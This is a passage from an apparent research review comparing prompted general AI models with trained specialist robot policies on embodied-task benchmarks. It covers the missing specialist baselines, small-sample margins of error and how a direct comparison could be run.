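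The system can only do well what its skills cover, and a trained skill has the same weaknesses as a specialist, such as reaching for where an object used to be. Information is also lost between the planner and the skills. A planner that sees a photograph after the movement has ended may not be able to tell a firm grip from a loose one, while a policy that adjusts many times a second can respond to a slip as it happens. The system is also slow. A PyRUA-Lean episode on RoboDojo lasts about 12.7 minutes and uses 750,000 input tokens, although part of that is repeated text that costs less.

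Pairing a strong model with a trained policy is also not always the best way to use it. GPT-6 Astra, with one recording in its prompt and no trained policy, beat HarnessVLA by about 15 points on the same benchmark. HarnessVLA may have had a weaker planner, however, and a fair test would give both systems the same one.

### No trained specialist on the same cases

Neither Embodied Agent Arena nor EmbodiedLab includes a trained specialist. Huang and colleagues compared ten general models, and Gao and colleagues compared seven. Their reference solutions are programs written for each task, so they show that the tasks can be solved but not how well a trained model would do. Neither benchmark therefore measures the gap between a specialist and a prompted agent.

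The nearest comparisons come from other studies, and their results conflict. The specialist RoboAgent scored 77.6% on ALFWorld with camera images. In the arena, Gemini 4 Argon solved 16 of 20 such tasks and Astra solved 14, which would put both models about level with RoboAgent. But with only 20 tasks, the margin of error is nearly 20 percentage points either way, and the arena supplies its own functions for searching and navigating.

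The arena's robot-arm results can mislead in a similar way. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each solved 8 of 10 LIBERO-PRO cases, but only two of the ten come from the groups with swapped objects, where trained VLAs' scores collapsed. The other eight appear to be ordinary LIBERO tasks, on which several VLAs score above 90%.

The specialist ERA still leads on EB-Manipulation with about 48%, while the best model in Zhou and colleagues' study reached 42% with tools. Those models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and none of the studies covered here reports an Astra score on that test. On RoboDojo, by contrast, Astra and PyRUA-Lean beat policies trained on the benchmark's own recordings. Those policies had only about 80 recordings per task, so they are a weak standard of comparison.

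Progress across model generations is easier to establish, because several studies ran successive models in the same harness. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on EB-ALFRED without tools, GPT-4o scored 48%, GPT-5 62% and Claude 4.6 81%. On RoboTwin 2.0, with one recording in the prompt, GPT-6 Astra scored 30 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. General models have clearly become much better at embodied tasks within about two years, but the evidence that they have caught up with good specialists is thin and depends on the benchmark.

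A direct test would take little work by the standards of this field because the arena's list of cases, starting states and evaluation code are public. A group with a trained model could run RoboAgent on the 40 household tasks and a VLA such as π0.5 on the LIBERO and RoboTwin cases. Forty tasks are enough to detect only a gap of about 20 points or more, so detecting a smaller one would require more cases from the same sources.
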